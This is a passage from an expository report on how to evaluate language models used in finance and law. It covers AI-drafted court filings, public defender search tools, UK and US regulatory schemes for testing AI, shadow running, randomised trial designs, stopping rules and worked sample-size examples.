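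Anything else that changed gradually after 2022, such as lawyers' fees or the kinds of dispute people have, could also explain the rise in self-representation. Self-representation did not jump suddenly when ChatGPT appeared, which is consistent with the slow spread of a new tool but also with many other causes. The evidence from different types of case is mixed. Self-representation rose a lot in civil rights cases and hardly at all in intellectual property cases, where a chatbot is perhaps less useful to a beginner, but it fell in immigration cases.

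Cohen-Sasson also checked 12,842 complaints from two types of case for signs of AI writing, using features such as vocabulary and variation in sentence length. Compared with the period before ChatGPT, an extra 9.8% of complaints showed these signs. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,271 more cases per quarter than before, or 35% of their new total. If the 9.8% applied to all types of case, and none of those complaints would have existed without AI, visible AI drafting would explain a little over a quarter of the increase. The rest would have to come from lighter use that the method misses, such as asking a chatbot whether to sue, or from causes other than AI.

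Among free-form complaints in cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI and 53.6% of the others, even though the first group cited more law. The models may have written complaints that sound legal but lack the necessary facts, or they may have helped people file weak cases they would otherwise have dropped. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters to a developer because only the first is a fault in the drafting. Weak cases also tend to end sooner, so the gap may narrow as pending cases finish.

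More people can win even as the average case gets worse. If the win rate holds steady and filings rise by half, wins also rise by half. Meanwhile, judges have more complaints to read and defendants have more to answer. A trial that gave a drafting tool to people who had already decided to sue would miss these effects.

### What public defenders want, and what one office built

Large datasets rarely explain why people use a tool or avoid it. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 current and former workers in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford them. Most (59%) had never used AI professionally, citing cost, office rules, worries about confidentiality and poor results. One could not afford a subscription to a commercial legal database, let alone an AI tool.

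The researchers had expected to talk mainly about legal research, the subject of most legal benchmarks. The defenders saw more promise in using models to go through evidence, such as hours of recordings and other digital files, so the researchers changed their questions. A small set of interviews is best used this way, to find out whether evaluators are testing the wrong task. The 17 people interviewed here are too few to show how common any opinion is. The team wrote to more than 150 lawyers and got few replies, and the most overworked defenders were presumably the least likely to answer.

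A related project with New Jersey's public defender office shows how a trial on real questions can change a product. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*) first asked experienced defenders to put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Although the tool had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, 66% of its answers had problems, including invented citations and missed legal subtleties. The team also considered searching all case law but rejected the idea because the search might return decisions that a higher court had since overturned.

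They settled on a search engine for the office's own work, mainly 2,896 appellate briefs from the past 25 years. The language model summarises each result but does not write arguments. Defenders tried 194 searches and judged 66% of the passages they rated to be relevant. By the raw percentages, the search engine was wrong about a third of the time and the chatbot about two-thirds. The consequences of an error matter more than this difference, because a defender can skip an irrelevant passage in seconds, but a false statement of law may end up in a brief.

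When the team trained search models on existing benchmarks, the models got worse at answering defenders' queries. The office's briefs are confidential, so the researchers built a public test from 170 of the real queries and publicly available documents. Search models ranked similarly on the public and private versions (a correlation of about 0.8), which suggests a way for other firms to share tests without sharing files. The project has not yet measured whether defenders write better briefs or whether their clients do better.

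### People who leave no record

Each of these sources leaves some cases out. Shin and colleagues could study only complaints that consumers had agreed to publish. Their software and Cohen-Sasson's method both detect AI-style text, so someone who plans a complaint with a chatbot and then writes it herself counts as a non-user. Successes are also missing, because judges don't write opinions just to note that a brief's citations were all real. A bank that monitors its own models may know about failures that outsiders don't.

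People who take no legal action after consulting a chatbot are the hardest to find. A tenant with a good claim may let the deadline to sue pass because a chatbot told her she would lose, and she will then appear in no court file or complaint database. If many people do the same, the records will include the extra lawsuits that AI encourages but not the ones it prevents. A legal clinic that offers a chatbot could look for such people by phoning a random sample of its users a few months later, including those who asked only one question.

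## Supervised live trials and what regulators ask for

A clinic that phones its users after a few months learns about harm that has already happened. A firm can limit that harm by giving a new model to a few customers, checking what happens to them, and adding more only if the results are good. Some regulators now supervise such launches, and others advise on them. Their schemes resemble the last stage of the clinical method, except that they often also aim to get new products onto the market.

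### AI Live Testing in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, proposed a scheme called AI Live Testing in April 2025. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Many firms said their AI prototypes often worked but never reached customers, because of unclear rules or a shortage of skills. The FCA wants the scheme to address these obstacles as well as safety. Its stated goal is to give firms the confidence to deploy AI in ways that support growth and benefit consumers.

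The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. Those still experimenting can use its separate Supercharged Sandbox. According to *Live Updates*, a digest of regulatory news, applicants for AI Live Testing need a mature proof of concept and go through a three-phase process. They have to document the model, its context and risks, and arrangements for governance, human oversight, evaluation and control. It makes sense to examine these together, because the same model can behave very differently in two products. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o weakened financial misconceptions under one instruction and strengthened some of them under another.

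Participants get help from FCA staff and from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing of AI systems. These are the two groups, as the FCA and its later announcement, FCA (2026), describe them:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
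| Uses include | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving | Investment support, credit score insights, payments made by AI agents, checks on customers' identity and for money laundering |

Scottish Widows, a pensions company owned by Lloyds, is in both groups, so the scheme covers 14 firms. Some of the systems are agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Others are small language models or combine neural networks with explicit rules.

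Advai and the FCA help firms work out how to evaluate their systems, manage the risks and monitor the systems once they are live. They help firms develop systems as well as assess them. Combining the two is efficient, but someone who helped build a product is not the ideal person to judge whether it is ready, and the FCA does not explain in its announcements how Advai separates the two jobs.

### Outputs and outcomes

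The FCA says the scheme will explore "output-driven validation", which presumably means judging a system by what it produces instead of explaining how it works. This is reasonable for a language model, whose inner workings are hard to explain, but it does not cover what the customer does after receiving the model's answer.

A pension provider that uses a model to suggest investments can check within days whether the suggestions follow the rules, and within months whether customers acted on them. It may wait decades to learn whether those customers retired with more money. The second group tests for about nine months, from April until the end of 2026, which is long enough for the first two checks but not the third. A test of fraud detection or complaints handling could get much closer to the result that matters in the same time.

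Some respondents to the consultation similarly wanted firms to track who gets accepted, refused or flagged, and whether this or the model itself changes over time. Others asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or firms should require 95%, and whether a model should match human staff or beat them. No single threshold would suit every product. Over 100,000 enquiries, the difference between 90% and 95% is 5,000 wrong answers. A firm can probably tolerate those extra errors if they concern branch opening hours, but even the 5,000 errors that remain at 95% are far too many if customers are asking whether to give up a guaranteed pension.

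The FCA published these comments without adopting them. Its announcements omit what each firm measures, the number of customers exposed to each system, the limits on what the system can do, and any comparison with customers who did not get it. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether any of these systems left customers better off, or whether any firm stopped a test because of harm.

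### Guidance ahead of the results

The FCA also promised a report on good and poor practice, which it published on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026). The report draws its examples from AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, supervision and other contact with the industry. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) that the report concentrates on how firms treat customers (especially vulnerable ones), on governance, and on keeping services running when something fails. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

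The timing was partly political, because a parliamentary committee had recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. Firms were also already using AI without being sure how existing rules applied, and waiting for the evaluation would have left them unsure for longer. Because the examples came before the evaluation, they reflect what supervisors consider good practice, and the trials have not yet shown how much each practice helps customers.

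*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on the companies that supply their AI. A single insurer can reduce its own dependence, but it cannot easily find out how many of its rivals use the same model. The FCA can ask all of them, and AI Live Testing would be a good place to start, since a record of which participants share an underlying model would show where their errors might coincide.

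Respondents pointed out that suppliers update large models continuously, often without the user seeing the change. A bank that tests a model in April may therefore be running a different one by December, and the April results may no longer apply. The bank could ask the supplier to keep the old version available, or repeat a fixed set of test questions every week to detect changes.

The FCA has since published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. The document came out on 24 November, while the second group was still testing agents that make payments.

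### What American bank supervisors recommend

US regulators have instead issued guidance on how a bank might check its own models. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, issued in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011 and divides validation into three parts. A model that forecasts whether borrowers will default illustrates how the parts fit together.

To check conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. They might object, for example, that all the loans in the data come from years when few people lost their jobs. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the forecasts with what borrowers actually did. In ongoing monitoring, it repeats such checks when its products, its customers or the economy change. Before any of this, the developers should state what the model is for. The bank should consider further analysis if it later wants to use the model for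 something else.

This is close to the distinction between task and outcome assumptions, though the guidance does not use those terms. Checking the purpose and the data mostly tests whether past cases resemble future ones, while outcomes analysis tests whether the forecasts match results. The guidance also says that an accurate model can be very risky if people misuse it, which a benchmark score would not show.

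SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, but many uses of language models would fit it badly even if it didn't, because it defines a model as a method for producing quantitative estimates. A bank can compare a default forecast of 4% with the share of borrowers who default, but a chatbot's explanation of an overdraft has no such number, so the bank first has to decide what would count as a good result. It might choose fewer unplanned overdrafts or fewer calls to the bank, and these measures could favour different chatbots.

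### "Super intelligence" in a bank

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed the excluded systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of that technology. The term therefore covers a bank's ordinary fraud-detection software, whereas AI researchers usually use it for a machine far more capable than any person. The OCC adds that it prepared the framework with the help of a system that meets its definition, and that a human reviewed and approved the text.

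The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify each use by those consequences, by how much authority the system has, and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

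A bank might use one language model to summarise internal meetings, explain fees to customers and move money between accounts. The model's benchmark score would be the same for all three jobs, but a wrong summary would waste some time, a wrong explanation might cost a customer a fee, and a wrong transfer might be impossible to recover. Under the OCC's approach, the bank would have reason to test transfers much harder than summaries. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors a bank might consider, along with the system's permissions, the sensitivity of the data and links with other systems.

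The law firm also describes two kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", somebody approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", somebody watches the system as it runs and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Banks might monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. How much testing is needed, and how independent the testers should be, may depend on the stakes.

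These are the main points of the two documents, set against the assumptions that a bank would need to check:

| Question for the bank | Kind | Federal Reserve | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tests resemble real use? | Task | State the purpose, test on new data and later periods, and reconsider if the use changes | Record what the system may do, who may use it and what data it may see |
| Do people use the output well? | Outcome | Make sure users understand the model's limits | Choose a level of human oversight that suits the risk |
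| Do good scores go with good results? | Outcome | Compare outputs with real results | Monitor average performance and rare, serious failures |
| Could several systems fail together? | Outcome | Consider shared data, assumptions and methods | Consider links between systems, with no requirement to add up the risks |

For the item in the last row, regulators ask for less in the newer document than in the older one. This is unfortunate because language models from a handful of suppliers are more likely to share errors than credit models that each bank built for itself.

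### Influence without permission

A bank can underestimate risk if it takes the OCC's emphasis on authority to mean only what the software has permission to do. The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment could only talk, yet it led many investors to choose the worse fund. A bank that looked only at permissions would class that chatbot as low-risk. The framework also counts the consequences of misuse, so a bank can read it in a better way.

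Human approval can give false comfort for the same reason. In the Los Angeles debt cases, law students caught most of the disqualifying defects, while the court let through all of those in its sample. Both arrangements had a human in the loop, so a supervisor learns very little from knowing that a bank has one until the bank measures how many errors its reviewers catch. A bank could do this by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue.

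### How much pressure banks face

Neither document binds a bank. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow SR 26-2 will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC wrote its framework for examiners and does not expect banks to use it even to assess themselves. Examiners should adapt their work to the size of the bank and the importance of each use.

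Bankers will probably read it anyway. Morrison Foerster notes that it gives them an idea of what examiners may consider, and a bank that expects a question has a reason to prepare an answer. But examiners have less power to press banks on these questions than they used to. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes a new rule from the OCC and another regulator that sets a higher threshold for formal criticism and leaves banks more responsible for managing risk. Regulators can still act on violations of the law or unsafe practices, though the harm may already have occurred by then.

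American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes SR 26-2 for not settling who governs AI agents. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The question is worth asking in any live trial, because somebody has to be able to switch the system off.

The flexible approach is useful because AI changes quickly. A detailed rule written in 2024 would have covered systems that few banks still use, and the OCC expects to update its framework regularly. But regulators could write a rule that doesn't depend on the technology, such as one requiring banks to compare results for customers with and without any new system.

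### Utah's legal sandbox and Garfield AI

Legal regulators have experimented too, mostly with who may provide legal services. In August 2020, the Utah Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox that allows legal help from companies that lawyers do not own, and some services that lawyers do not deliver. Participants report complaints and other data to the office that runs the sandbox. The office looks for three kinds of harm: clients get a poor legal result, fail to use their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or pay for a service they did not need.

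Utah rightly set out to measure these harms, which are outcomes, though its main measure, complaints, is less convincing. The office has recorded few complaints of harm among tens of thousands of services, but someone who loses a right through bad advice often does not know that she had it. Suppose there is one complaint per 5,000 services. If one harmed client in a hundred complains, then 100 of those 5,000 clients, or 2%, were harmed. If half of harmed clients complain, the rate is only 0.04%. An expert review of a random sample of finished cases could show which rate is closer to the truth, but the number of complaints cannot. Many of Utah's participants were also trying out new forms of ownership, so even an exact harm rate for the whole scheme would reveal little about language models.

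England's best-known example, Garfield AI, is a law firm rather than a trial. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in May 2025. It uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system may not propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before it takes any step. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

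The ban on case law removes the best-documented failure of language models in court. Raman and colleagues similarly suggest changing the setting until a failed assumption holds. The need for client approval is a weaker protection, because a plumber chasing an unpaid bill may be no better than the software at spotting a legal mistake. Debtors are also at risk. In England, as in Los Angeles, a debtor who does not respond can lose by default, so an inflated claim may succeed without anybody checking it. A good evaluation of Garfield would therefore cover what happened to debtors as well as how much money its clients recovered.

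Courts are in some ways better placed than firms to run a proper trial of a tool. They see both sides of a dispute, and they can train some judges or clerks before others, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group and get the tool later. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan randomised judges, and the study that Worledge and colleagues plan in Los Angeles could add evidence on whether court staff catch more defective claims.

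### Willing firms and missing comparisons

Critics of regulatory sandboxes mainly complain that the firms are volunteers, the trials lack comparison groups, and the regulators publish too little. All three complaints apply to AI Live Testing to some degree.

Firms choose to apply, and they must already have a mature product. Advai, NatWest and Palindrome all responded to the FCA's consultation before their roles in the scheme became public, which suggests that it attracts organisations with a strong interest in AI testing. Participating firms probably have better data and more careful staff than the average firm, so their results may be better than other firms should expect. The FCA said that it might admit more firms depending on how well their uses represented the industry. That could widen the range of products tested, but careless firms would still be unlikely to apply.

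Supervision is a better answer because it reaches firms that did not volunteer. The good and poor practice report draws on supervisory work, and Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 companies. That is far more firms than any trial could include. But firms may hide problems from a regulator that could punish them. Respondents wanted AI Live Testing kept separate from supervision for similar reasons, and a few proposed a "safe harbour" for firms that disclose failures.

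The lack of comparison groups is harder to excuse. If complaints fall after a bank introduces a chatbot, the chatbot may have helped, or customers may have had an easier few months. Giving the chatbot to a random half of customers would separate the two explanations, but a bank would need about 7,700 customers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 1% to 1.5%. NatWest could easily find them, but a start-up in the same scheme might not have that many customers in total, and it cannot use the customers of a bank testing a different product. The FCA could at least ask its largest participants to run such comparisons.

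The FCA can fairly reply to criticism about publication that it promised the evaluation report from the start and has already issued its guidance. In November 2026, the FCA (2026) also launched a platform with real-world examples of how financial firms use AI, to help others spot trends and opportunities. Most respondents had asked for more sharing of this kind, and there were repeated calls for success stories. But a collection of successes leaves out the failures, like a leaderboard on which vendors publish only their good scores. A firm deciding whether to launch an AI debt adviser would learn more from one that another lender tested and withdrew.

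## How the clinical stages would have to change

The clinical method starts with cheap tests and moves to expensive ones only when necessary, and finance and law can keep that order. But its five stages do not allow for opponents and markets that respond, results that take years to arrive, or harm that nobody can reverse. This longer sequence tries to cover them:

| Step | Change to the clinical method |
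|---|---|
| 1. Measure the mistakes people make now | Add |
| 2. Compare BenchmarkCards with the intended use | Keep, with extra questions |
| 3. Collect real questions and test the task assumptions | Keep |
| 4. Run the model in shadow | Add |
| 5. Rank the outcome assumptions | Alter, to count how hard the harm is to undo |
| 6. Test how opponents or markets respond | Add |
| 7. Run a randomised trial with caps and a stopping rule | Alter, often randomising groups or periods |
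| 8. Share errors with other firms, and retest after changes | Add |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Most of its parts come from established practice, but the arrangement is a proposal. The thresholds and trial designs below are also proposals unless a source is named.

### Measuring present practice

A firm that first measures how often its own staff make serious mistakes has less room to choose a lenient threshold for its model. Before seeing any of the model's results, it could commit in writing to launch only if people using the model make serious mistakes no more often than staff do now.

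The Los Angeles audit is a useful precedent because no one could have found the court's mistakes from its own records. Worledge and colleagues spent about 130 hours checking 188 files three times, which was enough to expose a problem but not to measure its size precisely.

Comparing cards and testing task assumptions need little change, but the card should list other firms that use the same model, if the supplier will name them, as well as the model's instructions.

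### Running the model in shadow

In shadow running, a model works on live cases but its output does not affect any decision. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On past images it scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

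For five months, a separate team ran the model on new patients while doctors treated them without seeing its predictions. The score fell to 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed. The main problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the files raised the score to 0.85. The researchers had also suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these barely helped. A retrained version scored 0.91 on a second group of new patients.

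Banks and courts are just as exposed to this kind of failure, for example when a price feed arrives late or a company starts scanning its forms differently. A backtest would miss such failures because it uses records from the old system.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations. Most reported technical accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against the truth at the site. This would be a serious omission in the debt court, where a model that approved everything could agree with staff nearly every time. Evaluators would have to check a sample of files themselves. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for stress tests on deliberately difficult inputs before a model leaves this stage. For a court, these might be files with missing pages or altered dates.

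Shadow running has an ethical problem of its own. If the model correctly flags an expired claim and nobody reads the flag, a debtor may lose wages over a debt that the company could no longer enforce. Someone outside the review team should read the most serious flags while the court can still set the judgment aside.

### Letting opponents and markets respond

Lawyers often rehearse an argument in front of colleagues who play the other side. A firm could test a drafting model similarly by paying outside lawyers to answer briefs, some drafted with the model and some without. A retired judge would score the exchanges. Half the outside lawyers would first read 20 earlier drafts by the same model. If those lawyers did better than the others against the model's briefs, the model would have a predictable weakness.

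A fund can learn about the market's response from its own orders. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) analyses an experiment by AHL Partners, a London hedge fund. Throughout 2016, the fund randomly assigned orders within set size limits in ten share-index futures markets to either human traders or an algorithm. The paper compares slippage, which is how much worse an order's average price was than the market's mid-price. Across about 2,300 orders, slippage was 0.011 percentage points higher with one method than with the other (p = 0.01), or about $2,200 on a $20 million order. The fund did not reveal whether the humans or the algorithm had the higher slippage.

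Because these were real orders, the slippage included any price movement they caused. A fund could go further and vary the size of its orders at random. By the square-root rule of thumb, if a share has a daily volatility of 2% and daily trading of $1 billion, an order of about $11 million would move the price by 0.21%. If the model's forecast gain is also 0.21%, the fund has little reason to trade more than that. Varying order sizes at random would show whether the rule holds for the shares the fund buys.

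A single firm cannot test what happens when its rivals adopt the same model. It can run several copies in a simulated market to look for faults, but only a regulator could stagger adoption across the real market.

### Randomising groups and periods

The usual trial randomises individuals, which works badly if one person's use of a model affects someone in the comparison group. Researchers have three main alternatives.

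A cluster trial randomises whole groups, such as courts or teams of advisers, and needs more cases because those within a group are correlated. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives correlations of 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and notes that the number of groups usually matters more than the number of people in each.

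A stepped-wedge trial introduces the tool to groups in random order until all of them have it. If 12 courthouses adopt an assistant, three could start each quarter. More of the later data comes from courts with the tool, so any general improvement over the year can look like an effect of the tool. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) therefore advises adjusting for time, and distinguishes comparisons between groups in the same period from before-and-after comparisons. It finds the design most convincing when an organisation is going to introduce the tool in phases anyway.

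A switchback experiment turns the tool on and off at random times for everyone. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a taxi app testing a new pricing formula. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behaviour changes the business left for the others, so the company switches the whole city instead. A broker could do the same with a model that sets its quoted prices, switching the entire trading desk each day.

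Effects can carry over from one period to the next. Halving the error of an estimate normally takes an experiment four times as long. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, show that with the carryover they study, a standard switchback must run eight times as long to do so, though discarding data from just after each switch recovers most of the loss. If the tool is randomly turned on or off once a day, a month of hourly records contains only 30 random assignments. Switchbacks suit trading better than law, because a clerk who has learned from an assistant which defects to look for will still remember them on days when it is off.

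Courts have nevertheless learned something from randomising individual cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Wisconsin bail trial that found little overall effect. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge saw the defendant's risk score only if the number was even.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial of the same scores in Utah. The trial covered 9,855 cases and randomised by defendant, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group. In the raw figures, judges required no cash bail in 23.6% of cases when they saw the score and 18.3% when they did not. About 17% of defendants in the group with scores were rearrested within two years, compared with 16% in the group without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same judges decided cases with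 and without scores, and could have applied what they learned from the scores to the cases without them, so the full effect on their decisions may be larger.

### Checking a proxy before trusting it

Validating a proxy requires more than showing that it correlates with the outcome. Clients who file their papers on time may win more often because they are better organised. If so, a chatbot that sends reminders could get more clients to file on time without helping them win.

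A legal clinic could look back at earlier changes, such as a new form or a telephone helpline, and compare each one's effect on punctuality with its effect on results a year later. If the changes that improved punctuality most also improved results most, punctuality is a reasonably safe proxy. With only four or five past changes, the evidence would be weak, so the clinic should keep following some clients to the end of their cases.

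Relying on a proxy can also direct help to the wrong people. Imai and colleagues object that a risk score predicts what will happen without intervention but not whether intervention would help. Suppose one tenant has a 90% chance of eviction with or without a lawyer, and another has a 50% chance without a lawyer and 20% with one. If lawyers are assigned by risk score, the first tenant gets the lawyer, though only the second would benefit.

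Some quick measures are good enough for a narrow decision. AHL found a difference in slippage within a year, far sooner than returns would usually show whether a strategy works. A firm can therefore use slippage to decide how to carry out an order, but not to judge whether the order was a good idea.

### Caps and stopping rules

A live trial should begin with actions that are easy to reverse, in line with the Federal Reserve's advice to limit the use of unvalidated models. A model might first draft letters that a lawyer reads, then prepare routine filings that the court lets parties amend, and only much later handle anything with a final deadline.

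A stopping rule states in advance what evidence will end the trial and who will act on it. Without one, a manager can keep finding reasons to wait another month. Checking the results repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless tool is tested five times at even intervals, at the usual 5% level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one test will signal a difference. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under a rule that the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977, a trial with five looks needs a p-value below about 0.016 at any one of them to declare a difference.

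A firm should probably accept more false alarms than that when checking for harm. Pausing a good tool means a few weeks without it, but continuing with a bad one may cost clients money they never recover.

### Sharing errors and testing again

A small practice with 200 filings a year would need 15 years to collect the 3,000 cases required to show that its model misses fewer than one deadline in 1,000. Fifty such practices could collect them in under four months by pooling their records. They might also find that the same model makes the same mistake at every practice. The 3,000 cases would then not be independent, and the shared mistake would be a more important finding than the error rate.

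Raman and colleagues propose two shared databases, one for randomised trials of language models and one for tests of particular assumptions. They take the idea from medicine's trial registers. Banks already exchange anonymised records of operational losses through an association called ORX. A version for language models should record how many times each firm used the model as well as how many errors the firm found. It could leave out client documents and describe only the type of task, the model version and the mistake.

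Contributors should also publish how strongly results correlate within teams. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* points out that the more complex sample-size formulas need figures that completed trials do not usually report.

Evidence about a model also goes out of date. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models, so finance and law have no well-tested routine to copy. Repeating every step after every change would be wasteful. If the supplier updates the model, the firm can repeat the task tests and a short shadow run. If the law changes, the firm has to correct the answer key before repeating the tests. Several Los Angeles judges, for example, are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, which could turn some correct approvals into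 mistakes. If opponents or trading conditions change, the earlier outcome trial is the evidence most in doubt.

### A trial in a debt court

Worledge and colleagues call their planned study with the Los Angeles court the next step in a "staged evaluation". Suppose a similar court wants to know whether an assistant can halve the share of judgments it wrongly grants, from 4% to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, each group needs

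n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140 cases

This calculation treats every case as independent. If the court randomises reviewers who each handle 50 cases, and results for the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.02, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.98 to about 2,250 cases per group. The two groups together would take up 15% of a year's 30,000 requests.

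The correlation and the present error rate are both uncertain, and the design is sensitive to them. These figures assume 50 cases per reviewer and three checks of each file at 14.1 minutes a check:

| Fall in wrongly granted judgments | Correlation | Cases per group | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | 0 | 1,140 | 1,600 |
| 4% to 2% | 0.02 | 2,250 | 3,200 |
| 4% to 2% | 0.05 | 3,930 | 5,500 |
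| 2% to 1% | 0.02 | 4,580 | 6,500 |

The court has plenty of cases, but checking them takes a lot of time. The court spends about 2,000 hours a year reviewing all 30,000 requests at four minutes each, so checking would take longer than that even under the second design.

A third checker is needed only when the first two disagree, because a third vote cannot change the majority when they agree. Judging by how often the original checkers agreed on each requirement, about one in three files would need a third checker. Limiting the third check to those files would cut the work from 3,200 hours to about 2,500 with no loss of accuracy.

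The number of reviewers is a bigger obstacle. The design needs about 90, but 2,000 hours is roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Giving each reviewer more cases would not solve this, because with a correlation of 0.02 each group needs at least 23 reviewers no matter how many cases each one handles.

A single court would do better to randomise by case, as in Utah, so that each reviewer has the assistant for some files and not for others. This removes most of the effect of differences between reviewers, but reviewers may learn from the assistant and improve on the other files too. If that lowered the comparison group's error rate from 4% to 3.5%, the trial would need about 1,860 cases per group and 2,000 hours of checking. That is still a lot, but one court could manage it over a year. Several courts together could randomise whole courts, which would keep what reviewers learn from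 the assistant out of the comparison group.

The trial should count valid claims that reviewers refuse as well as bad claims that they grant, since an assistant could reduce wrongful judgments just by making reviewers stricter. The checkers should review each case within days and pass serious errors in either group to a judge. Debtors in both groups would then be better protected than they are now. An independent lawyer could look at the results every three months and pause the trial if the assisted group was making clearly more serious mistakes.

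A trial would need only about 430 cases per group, before allowing for correlation, to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of judgments that award too much money. But a trial of amounts alone could make the assistant look better than it is at preventing the worst mistakes, because in the student trial it helped far more with inflated amounts than with claims that the court should refuse.

### A retail investment assistant

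Now suppose a brokerage wants an assistant that answers clients' questions about funds and can eventually prepare orders. It could apply the eight steps like this:

1. **Present practice.** Take 500 clients at random and work out what each pays a year in fund fees and trading costs. Have two advisers judge from the full file whether her holdings suit her.
2. **Cards.** Look for benchmarks with clients' own questions and long conversations, and list what no benchmark covers.
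3. **Task data.** Collect questions from 300 consenting clients and compare the assistant's advice with what it recommends when it has the full file.
4. **Shadow running.** For two months, have the assistant draft answers to live enquiries that staff handle as usual.
5. **Ranking.** Exclude pension transfers, which can be impossible to reverse. Give priority to testing whether clients act on good advice, and whether they sell in a falling market.
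6. **Responses.** Fund companies may rewrite their brochures to appeal to the model. Change the wording of a brochure but not the fees, and see whether the recommendation changes.
7. **Trial.** Randomise by household, because couples often decide together. The assistant only explains things for the first three months. After that it can prepare orders of up to 5% of a portfolio, which the client has to confirm the next day.
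8. **Sharing and retesting.** Report errors to a shared database, and repeat the third and fourth steps when the model or the tax rules change.

The proxy is the client's yearly cost as a percentage of her portfolio. A lower cost, unlike a good year in the market, is not a matter of luck. An extra half a percentage point in yearly costs leaves a portfolio about 14% smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. If costs vary between clients with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the brokerage needs about 390 clients per group to detect a fall of 0.1 points. To detect the same difference in returns, with a standard deviation of ten points, it would need about 157,000 per group.

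The proxy can fail, because a client who moves everything into cash also pays less. The two advisers should therefore judge a sample of portfolios again at the end, and the brokerage should not launch if more of them are unsuitable. It should measure costs after a year as well as after three months, in case clients switch back.

Under the stopping rule, reviewers check 300 randomly chosen recommendations each month, and the brokerage pauses the trial if eight or more are seriously unsuitable. If the true rate of seriously unsuitable recommendations is 1%, a pause happens by chance in about 1% of months, or in about 7% of six-month trials. If the true rate is 4%, each monthly check has about a 90% chance of triggering a pause. The trial also stops at once if a single fault affects more than ten clients, since the cause is already known and there is no reason to wait for the monthly sample.

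Six months of calm markets would not show what clients do in a crash. After launch, the brokerage could withhold the assistant from a random 10% of households for a few years and compare the two groups when the market next falls sharply.

### The cost to small firms

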